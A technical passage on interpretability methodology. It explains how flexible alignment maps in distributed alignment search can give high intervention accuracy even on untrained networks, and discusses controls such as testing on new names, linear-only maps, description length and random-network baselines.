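The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. For one variable and $n$ inputs, there are $n^2$ combinations, and $n^2 - n$ of them never occur naturally. With 1,000 inputs, that is 999,000 entries. If two variables take their values from separate sources, there are $n^3$ combinations.

With infinitely many inputs, the proof also has to show that there are enough unused hidden states. If we can put the inputs in a numbered list, we can also list all pairs of inputs and all the interventions built from them. The combinations that need a hidden state are therefore countable. Any region of space, however small, contains uncountably many points, which is more than a numbered list can include, so there are enough unused states for all the combinations.

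By assumption, at least one hidden state makes the required output strictly the most probable. Because the network is continuous, every state within some small distance of it gives the same output. This ball contains uncountably many states, and real inputs and earlier interventions account for only countably many of them, so every combination can have its own unused state.

An algorithm can have variables in several layers, so Sutter and colleagues construct the map one layer at a time. They show that three conditions hold at each layer:

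- The coordinate assigned to a variable determines that variable's value.
- After all the swaps so far, the rest of the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.
- The spare coordinates determine the values of all earlier variables.

The conditions hold at the input because the network solves the task. Suppose they hold up to some layer. If the algorithm has no variables in the next layer, the map leaves the neurons there as they are. Otherwise, it repeats the XOR construction, giving every state that can reach the layer a different number on each coordinate and sending each new combination of numbers to an unused state with the right output. The spare coordinates record the base run, including any earlier swaps, so later layers have the information they need.

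When the variables are in several layers, the network must also keep the edited states distinct as it processes them, which is a stronger requirement than keeping real inputs distinct. This requirement does not arise when all the variables are in one layer, as in many DAS experiments, because then only the final output matters.

### A smooth map can store the table

The map in the proof can jump arbitrarily between neighbouring points, whereas a normalizing flow is smooth. But smoothness does not rule out lookup tables when the number of inputs is finite.

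Michor and Vizman prove in *n-transitivity of certain diffeomorphism groups* that in any connected space with two or more dimensions, a smooth bijection with a smooth inverse can send any $n$ distinct points to any other $n$ distinct points. *Homology stability for symmetric diffeomorphism and mapping class groups* (2015) gives an intuitive reason. We can slide the points to their targets one at a time, along paths that avoid the others. Points on a line cannot pass each other, and *On the transitivity of the group of orbifold diffeomorphisms* (2019) notes that the result fails there. For example, no smooth bijection of the line sends 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 2, respectively.

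Michor and Vizman also prove the result for maps that preserve volume, as RevNets do. This does not guarantee that a RevNet can represent the required map, but for the XOR table we can construct one with just two blocks. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two neurons, and let $s$ and $b$ be the source and base numbers that should appear as the new coordinates. The two blocks carry out four steps:

1. Add $3y$ to $x$. The 16 hidden states now all have different values of $x$.
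2. Add $G(x)$ to $y$, with $G$ chosen so that $y$ becomes $10s + b$.
3. Add $F(y)$ to $x$, with $F$ chosen so that $x$ becomes $s$.
4. Subtract $10x$ from $y$, which leaves $b$.

For example, the hidden state (1, 3) should have the coordinates (3, 1). The steps turn it into (10, 3), (10, 31), (3, 31) and finally (3, 1). $G$ and $F$ each need to be correct at only 16 points, and a smooth curve can pass through all of them. A small network with one hidden layer of about 16 units can also fit the points.

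The same method works for any finite table and for longer hidden states, with suitable multipliers in place of 3 and 10. Two blocks are enough if their inner networks are wide enough, because a lookup table only has to be right at the listed points. The universality theorems for flows concern approximation over a whole region.

Width is a serious limit in practice. If the entries are arbitrary yes-or-no values, storing the table for 1,000 inputs takes 999,000 bits. The roughly 5,000 weights of the RevNet for the equality task hold at most 160,000 bits at 32 bits each, so they could not store most tables of this size.

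A smooth map also has to be very steep wherever neighbouring states need distant coordinates. For example, placing the closest third-layer states of the equality network 1 unit apart would require a slope of more than 3,000. Such a map is hard to train and magnifies rounding errors.

With infinitely many inputs, the construction can fail if the map must be smooth. If a sequence of hidden states converges to another hidden state, any continuous map must preserve that convergence, but a lookup table may not. This problem doesn't arise in experiments, because they use finitely many inputs.

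### Why transformers keep inputs distinct

A second theorem by Sutter and colleagues supports the assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state. If a transformer's weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, the transformer is injective up to each layer with probability 1. A collision would require some weight to take one exact value, which has probability zero.

A simplified case shows how this works. A transformer layer adds its result to the state it received. Suppose two inputs have different values $h_1$ and $h_2$ before the layer, which adds $w m_1$ to one and $w m_2$ to the other, where $w$ is a random weight. They collide only if

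$$h_1 + w m_1 = h_2 + w m_2$$

If $m_1 = m_2$, a collision is impossible because $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ. Otherwise, a collision occurs only if $w$ equals $(h_2 - h_1)/(m_1 - m_2)$, which is a single number. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the total probability of a collision is still zero.

The theorem covers only untrained transformers, and it treats the activations at all token positions as one hidden state, whereas DAS usually intervenes at one position. Sutter and colleagues conjecture that a single position is also enough if the model encodes the order of the tokens.

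Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, fill both gaps for the last token. They prove that in a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, different prompts almost surely have different final states at this position, even after training. The argument has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
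2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights gives them different states. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and random initial weights avoid a collision with probability 1.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights, but it can't concentrate it on a set with no volume. Any finite number of training steps therefore preserves the result.

The proof requires smooth activation functions, a limited context length and small enough training steps. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions. Collisions are possible if someone deliberately sets the weights to cause them, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

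Tests on trained models agree with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 small. Their algorithm used the states at every position and tried tokens one at a time until the predicted state matched.

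von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theory to each layer separately and tested Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

The proofs assume real numbers with unlimited precision. A last-token state in Llama 3.1 has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. There are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state. This hardly matters for a DAS experiment, which uses comparatively few prompts.

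Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives causal analysis and probing a sound foundation, because the information is always present. Injectivity is also a problem for non-linear alignment maps, because if a hidden state determines the whole prompt, it determines every variable that can be calculated from the prompt, including variables the model never computes.

### What the theorem leaves open

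The theorem proves that a perfect map exists but not that gradient descent can find it. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of how the network responds to them, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the map will work on new inputs. A lookup table built for 1,000 sentences has no entry for a new sentence, and one of their maps for an untrained language model failed on names that were not in the map's training data.

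The RevNets did generalise to new interventions on the equality task, so memorising a table cannot explain those scores. A rule that recodes the network's variables could explain them, as in the four-bit circuit. The theorem therefore shows that a wrong hypothesis can have a perfect IIA, but it does not show how a trained map reached a particular score.

The theorem also excludes networks that cannot do the task, so it does not cover high scores on networks with random weights. The XOR construction suggests why such scores are possible. Suppose a network outputs 0 on all four inputs, but some unused hidden states would make it output 1. The map can still send all 12 unnatural combinations to hidden states that produce the right output. It fails only when we swap 01 or 10 with itself, because the hidden state then does not change and the network gives its usual wrong answer. IIA is therefore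 14 out of 16, or 87.5%.

With more inputs, the ceiling gets closer to 100%. If we draw the base and source independently from 1,000 equally likely inputs, only one swap in 1,000 pairs an input with itself. A network that gets half the inputs wrong could therefore reach an IIA of 99.95%, as long as its hidden states are distinct and every answer is reachable.

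## Experiments on networks with random weights

Experiments on untrained networks show how much an alignment map can achieve by itself. A network whose weights are still at their random starting values has learned nothing about the task. If the answer is yes or no and both are equally common, the network is right about half the time, so an algorithm that solves the task gives a different answer from the network on about half of all inputs, even without any intervention. Such an algorithm can't correctly describe how the network works, so a high IIA must come from the map.

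The theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't cover such networks, so researchers have had to measure how well trained maps score on them.

### A map that does the comparing itself

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a map can succeed. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1, and the task is to say whether they are equal. The untrained network combines them with arbitrary weights:

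$$h_1 = 0.5a + 0.2b, \qquad h_2 = 0.1a - 0.3b$$

The rest of the network answers "equal" if $h_2$ is positive and "unequal" otherwise.

| Inputs | Hidden state | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (0.7, −0.2) | unequal | equal |
| 1, −1 | (0.3, 0.4) | equal | unequal |
| −1, 1 | (−0.3, −0.4) | unequal | unequal |
| −1, −1 | (−0.7, 0.2) | equal | equal |

The network gets two of the four inputs right, which is chance. But the random weights have not destroyed any information. The inputs are equal exactly when $h_1$ is more than 0.5 away from zero, and one additive coupling layer can make use of this:

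$$y_1 = h_1, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + g(h_1)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if $h_1$ is more than 0.5 away from zero, and −1 otherwise. We assign $y_2$ to the algorithm's variable, which records whether the inputs are equal.

For the base (1, −1) and the source (1, 1), the source's $y_2$ is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so the edited coordinates are (0.3, 0.8). The inverse subtracts $g(0.3)$, which is −1, and gives the hidden state (0.3, 1.8). The network now outputs "equal", as the algorithm predicts.

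All eight swaps that change the variable's value succeed in this way. In the other eight, the two values of $g$ cancel and the network gives its usual answer for the source, which is correct in four of them. IIA is therefore 75%, although the network never compares $a$ with $b$.

No linear map can exceed 50% here, ignoring exact ties. If we flip the signs of $a$ and $b$ in both the base and the source, the edited state changes sign and the network's answer flips, but the algorithm's prediction stays the same. So exactly one of the two swaps, the original or the one with flipped signs, succeeds.

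A non-linear map can exceed 75%, but only if the coordinates assigned to the variable also encode other information. If they encoded only the variable, swapping in an equal value would leave the hidden state unchanged, so any wrong answer would stay wrong. If they also encode information about the source input, the lookup-table construction from the XOR example works here too, and again reaches at most 87.5%.

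### Rotations on random networks

When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they also tried to fit a rotation to a frozen, untrained network that scored 50% on the hierarchical equality task. They kept the input at 16 dimensions and varied the number of hidden neurons, expecting a larger layer to contain more random structure that the search could exploit. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

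The two-neuron example suggests why width matters. The absolute value of $h_1$ is 0.7 when the inputs are equal and 0.3 when they aren't. If the network had two more neurons, one computing ReLU($h_1$) and the other ReLU($-h_1$), their sum would be this absolute value. A linear map could then separate equal inputs from unequal ones. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly this pair, but a weighted sum of thousands of random neurons can approximate the absolute value.

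Geiger and colleagues concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. Their results on small networks support this, but their results on wide ones make it doubtful, since a rotation raised the score of a network that could not do the task. It is hard to say which case a language model resembles, because its hidden states have thousands of dimensions but its input is also much richer than the 16 numbers these networks received.

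Besides the equality network, Sutter and colleagues cite CausalGym as a source of above-chance scores on random models. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts published this benchmark of interpretability methods on linguistic tasks in 2024.

### RevNets on untrained MLPs

Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the equality task with non-linear maps, fitting the algorithm that computes both equalities to the first layer of their MLP. On the untrained network, their most complex RevNet reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. That score is the best of five random seeds, so a typical run may have scored lower. As the network trained, simpler maps also gradually reached higher scores.

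The first layer is easy for a flexible map to align. In these MLPs, the first hidden state is the input multiplied by a 16-by-16 matrix, before any activation function. A random matrix of this kind is invertible with probability 1, so the hidden state contains the whole input in scrambled form. The map can recover the objects and compare them itself. It then has to produce hidden states that lead to the right answer after passing through the remaining random layers.

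As with the trained networks, memorisation can't explain the score, because the test interventions use new objects. The RevNet must have learned a rule for comparing objects that works at least approximately on new inputs.

The assigned coordinates also carried much more information than the two equalities. Each equality had eight coordinates, so together they used all 16 dimensions. Because the map is invertible, these coordinates had to hold everything in the hidden state, including the identities of the objects.

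Sutter and colleagues found that, in untrained networks, it was easier to fit a map to the later layers. This makes sense if the main difficulty is controlling the output. At the third layer, the map only has to move the state to the correct side of a flat boundary. At the first layer, the edit also has to keep its intended effect through two more random layers.

RevNets also often scored above 80% on untrained networks in the distributive-law task, where doing nothing scores about 50%. In the earlier result on that task, two rival algorithms both fitted a trained network, and both might have been correct descriptions of it. An untrained network doesn't solve the task by any algorithm, so the high scores here can't be explained that way.

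### The indirect object identification task

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small in 2023. The text introduces two people, one of whom then gives or says something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana".

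The hypothesis is the ABAB-ABBA algorithm, where A is the first person mentioned and B is the second. The example has the pattern ABBA, because the completed text mentions Juana, Kristi, Kristi and Juana in that order. If Juana gave the mango to Kristi, the pattern would be ABAB. The algorithm's single inner variable records whether the pattern is ABAB. The algorithm outputs B if it is and A if it is not.

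Suppose the source is "Omar and Lena found a coin. Omar gave it to", which has the pattern ABAB. If we give the Juana sentence this value, the algorithm outputs that sentence's second name, "Kristi", because the source supplies only the pattern and the names still come from the base.

The evaluation compares only the first tokens of the two names in the base input, so random guessing is right about half the time. The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy, because the names and the variable together determine the answer, and the algorithm therefore doesn't specify how the model combines several intermediate results.

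### Untrained and trained Pythia models

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They intervened at the middle layer and assigned half of the hidden state's dimensions to the variable.

IIA with the RevNet was essentially perfect on the untrained models of all four sizes. Because these models had learned nothing from text, this result can't reflect a learned mechanism for tracking who gives what to whom.

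Of the fully trained models, only the two larger ones learned the task. The RevNet could still fit the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, but less accurately than to their untrained versions. Someone judging by IIA alone would conclude that training made these two models less like the algorithm, when they don't implement it before or after training.

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because small language models saturate late in training. The models' hidden states then point in increasingly similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information. If this is right, the lower score reflects the geometry of the hidden states and has little to do with the model's ability.

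The maps did not need to be large compared with the models. If each inner network has one hidden layer of 64 units, an eight-layer RevNet for the 410M model has about a million weights, roughly 0.3% of the model's size. So the problem isn't limited to maps larger than the network, like those in the equality task.

### Following one model through training

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so Sutter and colleagues could test the 410M model at different stages. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

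| Alignment map | IIA as the model trains |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Follows the model's accuracy, close to perfect only at the end |

The eight-layer map scores as high before step 3,000 as after it, so its scores don't show whether the model has learned anything. The simpler maps' scores do change with training, and the map depth needed for a perfect score falls as the model improves, plausibly because the trained model does more of the computation itself and leaves less for the map.

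The dip at step 1,000 comes before the model learns the task. At this stage, language models tend to predict tokens according to how common they are, largely regardless of context. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden state then has little influence on the output, which would make the model harder to steer. The four-layer map fit the untrained model more easily than the model at step 1,000, so its score did not simply rise with the model's knowledge.

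Sutter and colleagues note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task. Their intuition is that the linear map is the trustworthy one, but they say they can't justify this formally.

### Sudden success and unexplained failure

Training the maps was sometimes erratic. The sudden drop in loss described earlier, after about 6,000 steps, occurred with the untrained 31M model. Two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256 take about 7,800 steps, so less than a quarter of the training remained. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network performs poorly for a long time and then improves abruptly. The language model was frozen throughout, so only the map can have changed.

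Sutter and colleagues also tested five versions of the 410M model that had trained from different random seeds. In most cases, they found perfect alignments with the non-linear map. There were two exceptions:

- Seed 4 never learned the task, even after full training.
- Seed 3 learned the task, but even the RevNet reached only a poor IIA.

The failure on seed 3 probably resulted more from the search than from the model. The researchers suspect that the map trained badly, and limited computing power kept them from tuning it extensively. The theorem also suggests that a good map exists, since this model does solve the task. The same procedure therefore produced near-perfect scores for models with random weights and a low score for a model that could do the task.

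### Why two possible answers make it easy

The mechanism in Pythia is probably similar to that in the two-neuron example. A transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states, so the hidden states at the middle layer still determine the names and the pattern, and the RevNet can compute the pattern from them. It then only has to make one name's token more probable than the other's, which doesn't require the rest of the model to understand the sentence.

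The structure of a transformer helps with this last step because each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so a change made in the middle of the model can reach the output. Because only two names are compared, a large enough change in a suitable direction determines the answer, even if the model would normally rank an unrelated word above both.

But the right direction depends on the names. The direction that makes "Kristi" more likely than "Juana" differs from the one that makes "Lena" more likely than "Omar". In an untrained Pythia model, the vector that represents a name in the input has no systematic relation to the vector that makes it a likely output. The map would have to learn the connection separately for each name, which would explain why it failed on names outside its training data. The main experiment tested on new sentences, but the names in them could also appear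 in training.

The near-perfect scores also imply that the assigned half of the hidden state, which the maps swapped, carried information about the source sentence beyond the pattern. If half of the pairs have the same pattern and the untrained model guesses between the names, a map that transferred only the pattern could not exceed an IIA of about 75%, as in the two-neuron example.

### The same shortcut in trained models

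Sutter and colleagues tested only one language task and one family of models with random weights, so it isn't clear how widely the near-perfect scores would hold. But later work shows that maps can exploit the same mechanism in trained models, and that these maps can be almost as simple as a rotation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues generalise their example of the inert gender neuron. A map can link a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output when someone moves the hidden state along it.

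The function $g$ does this in the two-neuron example, but here the link is linear. The researchers rotated the hidden state, applied an invertible 2-by-2 matrix to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of the two resulting coordinates. In Pythia with 1 billion parameters, they found a map under which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model would not need to implement it.

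The second case is the carried digit in two-digit addition. This is a more serious problem because researchers had proposed the carry as a genuine variable. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a one. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map succeeded across layers.

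But Llama barely seems to use the subspace that the map found. When the researchers removed this two-dimensional subspace at layer 20, where the swap worked best, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. If all pairs of last digits are equally common, 45% of sums involve a carry, so removing the model's only record of the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. The test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

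Two other results support the same reading. The researchers could use the direction that separates carries to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying procedure would do. They also moved hidden states around the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. For both the carried digit and the gender rule, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. When they repeated this for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

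## How to tell recovered structure from structure the map adds

A RevNet can score almost 100% on a language model that has learned nothing, so the same score on a trained model isn't enough to show that the map recovered structure from the model. One way to get more evidence is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data.

### Testing the map on new names

In the main Pythia experiments, names from the training set could reappear in the test set. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410M model with no names shared between the two sets, again intervening at the middle layer.

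| Model | Linear map | RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | failed | failed |
| Fully trained | reasonably high IIA | perfect IIA |

The paper's main discussion mentions only the failure, but the success on the trained model matters just as much, because if both models had failed, the test would have shown only that the maps depend on familiar names.

Suppose a test sentence introduces "Pavel" and "Ines", and the swap changes its pattern from ABBA to ABAB. A trained model's later layers can then pick out the second name, whatever it is, so a map that has learned how the model stores the pattern also works for new names. An untrained model has no such mechanism, so the map has to learn to favour each name separately.

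This result covers only one task, one model and one kind of change. Names may suit the test unusually well, because an untrained model treats each one as an unrelated token. In the equality task, the objects are lists of numbers, and RevNets on untrained MLPs scored above 80% on objects that weren't used to train them. A harder test might be to train the map on one range of numbers and evaluate it on another, provided the network itself can handle both.

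A map that generalises can still describe the wrong algorithm. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm, the RevNet fitted the rival algorithm on new interventions too. Generalisation shows that the map relies on some regularity, but that regularity may not be the hypothesised variable.

### Explanation as prediction

Geiger and colleagues, in the philosophical paper that recodes a four-bit circuit, explain why generalisation should matter. They accept that, if any bijection is allowed, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They are willing to keep this broad definition of implementation because anyone with a perfect map knows how to edit the network to get each result the algorithm predicts.

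Being able to control a network through interventions doesn't establish how it works. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions, but this agreement doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also let us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general.

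A similar test for a language model could change the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two bounds. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants. They expect a map to predict poorly if its coordinates don't match how the network works.

Nobody has established how many variants a map should handle, or how different they should be, to meet this standard. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks. Prediction also can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same outputs, such as And-Or and And-Or-And, unless they lead to different expectations about further training.

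Geiger and colleagues also note that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and write that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This fits the result for the algorithm that copies the first object, where the RevNet stayed near chance. But RevNets reached near-perfect scores for the other algorithms Sutter and colleagues tested, so the difficulty of training does not reliably prevent a map from adding structure.

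### Keeping the map linear

The simplest way to limit what a map can add is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers may have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

Restricting the map to be linear may lose little in large language models. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But the small recurrent networks with onion representations do store variables this way, and a linear map would miss them. A low score with a linear map can therefore mean either that the variable is absent or that it is stored non-linearly.

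Testing only linear maps also risks circular reasoning, because the method assumes linear encoding and a high score therefore can't show that the assumption is right. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of map, but they had no formal way to interpret the result for Pythia, where the linear map followed the model's accuracy most closely.

Even that linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. If the map only moved information the model had already computed, we would expect the model's mistakes to carry over, so the map probably did some of the computation.

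A network with two neurons shows how a rotation can do this. The first neuron, $p$, is 1 or −1 and always records the correct answer, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second neuron, $n$, is an unrelated number between −0.3 and 0.3, and the network answers according to its sign. The network is therefore right half the time. If we swap along the 45-degree diagonal, the second neuron becomes

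$$n' = \frac{n_b + n_s}{2} + \frac{p_s - p_b}{2}$$

When the base and source have different values of $p$, the second term is 1 or −1 and outweighs the first, so the network always gives the answer that matches the source's $p$. For example, the base (−1, −0.2) and the source (1, 0.1) give $n' = 0.95$. When the values match, the second term is zero and the network is right half the time. If both cases are equally common, IIA is 75%, which is 25 points above the network's accuracy.

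### The earlier dispute over probes

Sutter and colleagues compare the dilemma with an earlier dispute, which researchers never settled, about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe can memorise the right answers or compute them itself, while a weak one can miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for probes that predict grammatical categories. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe predicts arbitrary labels almost as well as real grammatical categories, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. CausalGym later applied this method to causal interventions.

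An alignment map can be tested on an invented rule that the network has no reason to follow, such as one in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If a type of map fits the invented rule about as well as the rule under study, a high score for the rule under study is weak evidence that the network follows it. The comparison is fair only if the two rules are about equally hard to fit, which can be difficult to judge.

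Pareto probing, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed in 2020, plots accuracy against complexity for many probes. It keeps each probe that no other beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other, and these form a curve called the Pareto frontier. For alignment maps, we could draw one curve for the trained network and another for an untrained copy. The results for the 410M Pythia model suggest that the curves would differ, since simpler maps reached perfect scores as training progressed.

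The curves depend on how we measure complexity. Counting parameters can be misleading, since a rotation can have more of them than a non-linear map. We could instead measure how well a map can memorise random answers, by shuffling the algorithm's predicted outputs among the training interventions, training the map on them and recording its training score. This tests flexibility more directly, but the result also depends on the network the map is applied to and on how long we train the map.

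### Measuring complexity in bits

Voita and Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers judge probes by minimum description length, which measures accuracy and complexity on the same scale. Suppose two people both have the inputs, and one must send the other the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because it predicts most outputs. But the sender must also use bits to convey the probe, either by describing its weights or by sending enough examples for the receiver to train it.

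The second approach, called an online code, carries over easily to alignment maps. We divide the interventions into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$. With two possible answers, the outputs in the first block cost one bit each. We then train the map on the blocks sent so far and use it to encode the next one:

$$L = |B_1| - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \sum_{j \in B_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\varphi_i}(y^{*}_j)$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the map trained on the first $i$ blocks, and $y^{*}_j$ is the algorithm's output for intervention $j$. A map that needs a huge number of examples produces a long message even if its final score is perfect.

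This could count against some of the maps for random networks. With the untrained 31M Pythia model, the sudden drop in loss came only after the map had seen every example once. This slow start would probably make an online code much longer, although repeated training on the early blocks might bring the drop forward. We would also need to know how quickly a map learns on a trained model, where optimisation can be difficult too.

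### Why there is no agreed exchange rate

Description length seems to offer a way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but the weighting depends on the researcher's choices. Suppose that, on the equality task, a rotation reaches an IIA of 80% and a RevNet reaches 100%. Correcting the predicted outputs then takes about 0.72 bits per intervention with the rotation and none with the RevNet. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the rotation's 120 free parameters need 3,840 bits and the RevNet's roughly 5,000 weights need about 160,000.

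| Interventions | Total bits with the rotation | Total bits with the RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4,600 | about 160,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 726,000 | about 160,000 |

The rotation wins with 1,000 interventions and the RevNet wins with a million, although the network and each map's score stay the same. The RevNet starts to win at about 216,000 interventions, or at about 54,000 if we store each parameter in 8 bits.

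When maps are compared by description length, adding examples can make a more complicated map look worthwhile. This is a bigger problem for alignment maps than for probes. Labelled examples for a probe are often scarce, but a researcher can easily generate more interventions for an alignment map, since 1,000 inputs give a million pairs of base and source. With an online code, the researcher doesn't have to choose a number of bits per weight, but the result still depends on the training method, the map's design and the size of the blocks.

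To set a principled trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, we would need some independent evidence of how complicated the network's own encodings are. If we knew that a network stored a variable along a certain kind of curve, we could allow maps just flexible enough to follow it. But researchers usually train the map to find out how the network stores the variable.

Even with a perfect measure of simplicity, several explanations might remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They checked every set of neurons for the inner variables of two candidate algorithms, without learning a rotation or any other change of coordinates. Both algorithms reached perfect IIA, each in several places. The network is tiny, so the result may not carry over to larger ones,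 but it shows that rival explanations can arise even without flexible maps.

Two explanations can also be equally simple. For XOR, an algorithm that first copies $x_1$ is as complicated as one that first copies $x_2$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using a richer set of interventions in such cases, since a test that distinguishes the algorithms is more useful than a preference for simplicity. If several explanations still fit, it recommends reporting all of them.

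### Comparing scores with random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The paper likens random neural networks to the salmon and proposes running the full analysis on them as a routine check.

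For DAS, this would mean training a new alignment map on each of several networks with the same architecture and different random weights. If $r$ of the $B$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The eight-layer RevNet would fail this test on the original Pythia data because its scores on random models were near-perfect. With separate names, the trained model would probably pass.

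Randomising only one block of the network tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using an earlier checkpoint tests whether it depends on later training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the comparison with random networks to probes, which removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of other effects.

The main drawback for DAS is that every random network needs its own map. This is manageable for small models. Sutter and colleagues ran all their Pythia experiments, including the search for good training settings, in about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Repeated runs would also show how much IIA varies, which researchers often omit by reporting a single figure.

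However, scoring higher than a random network shows only that training made a difference. A map can still combine two features the model learned into a variable the model never uses.

### Checking whether the model makes the connection

The false positives that Sutter and colleagues describe in *Parasite Features* are of this kind. A linear map links a direction $d$ that separates the inputs to a direction $s$ that controls the output. To do so, it can use the coordinates $y_1 = d$ and $y_2 = s - ad$, where $a$ is any number. If we swap $y_1$, the output direction becomes

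$$s' = s_b + a\,(d_s - d_b)$$

The map now makes $d$ control the output, and $a$ sets how strongly. When the base and source differ in the property, $a$ must be large enough to change the answer. When they agree, $a$ must be small enough that minor differences in $d$ don't change the answer.

Suppose $d$ is between 0.9 and 1.1 for one group of inputs and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. The output is reliably positive when $s$ is above 0.1 and reliably negative when $s$ is below −0.1, and on real inputs $|s|$ is always between 0.4 and 0.5. The two groups differ by at least 1.8 in $d$, and the edit may have to move $s$ from −0.5 to 0.1, so $a$ must be more than about 0.33. Within a group, $d$ varies by at most 0.2 and $s$ can safely move by 0.3, so $a$ must be less than 1.5, and any value between these limits works.

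This calculation reproduces the main condition in their theorem. It also shows why such false positives may be common, because the range of $a$ that works widens as the model separates the two groups more cleanly. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control the sentiment of the model's output.

These checks are harder to use with a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues could plot the whole subspace because it had only two dimensions, but the RevNets for Pythia assigned half of the hidden state to the variable. Removing that much would probably damage performance whether or not the model used the variable. A non-linear map with one or two assigned coordinates would be easier to check.

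Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as a false connection. Makelov, Lange and others earlier described interventions that work by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally inactive direction that can change it, and they called the results illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make an intervention misleading. Sutter and colleagues therefore define parasite features by whether the two directions are causally unrelated, which they acknowledge is difficult to define precisely in a neural network.

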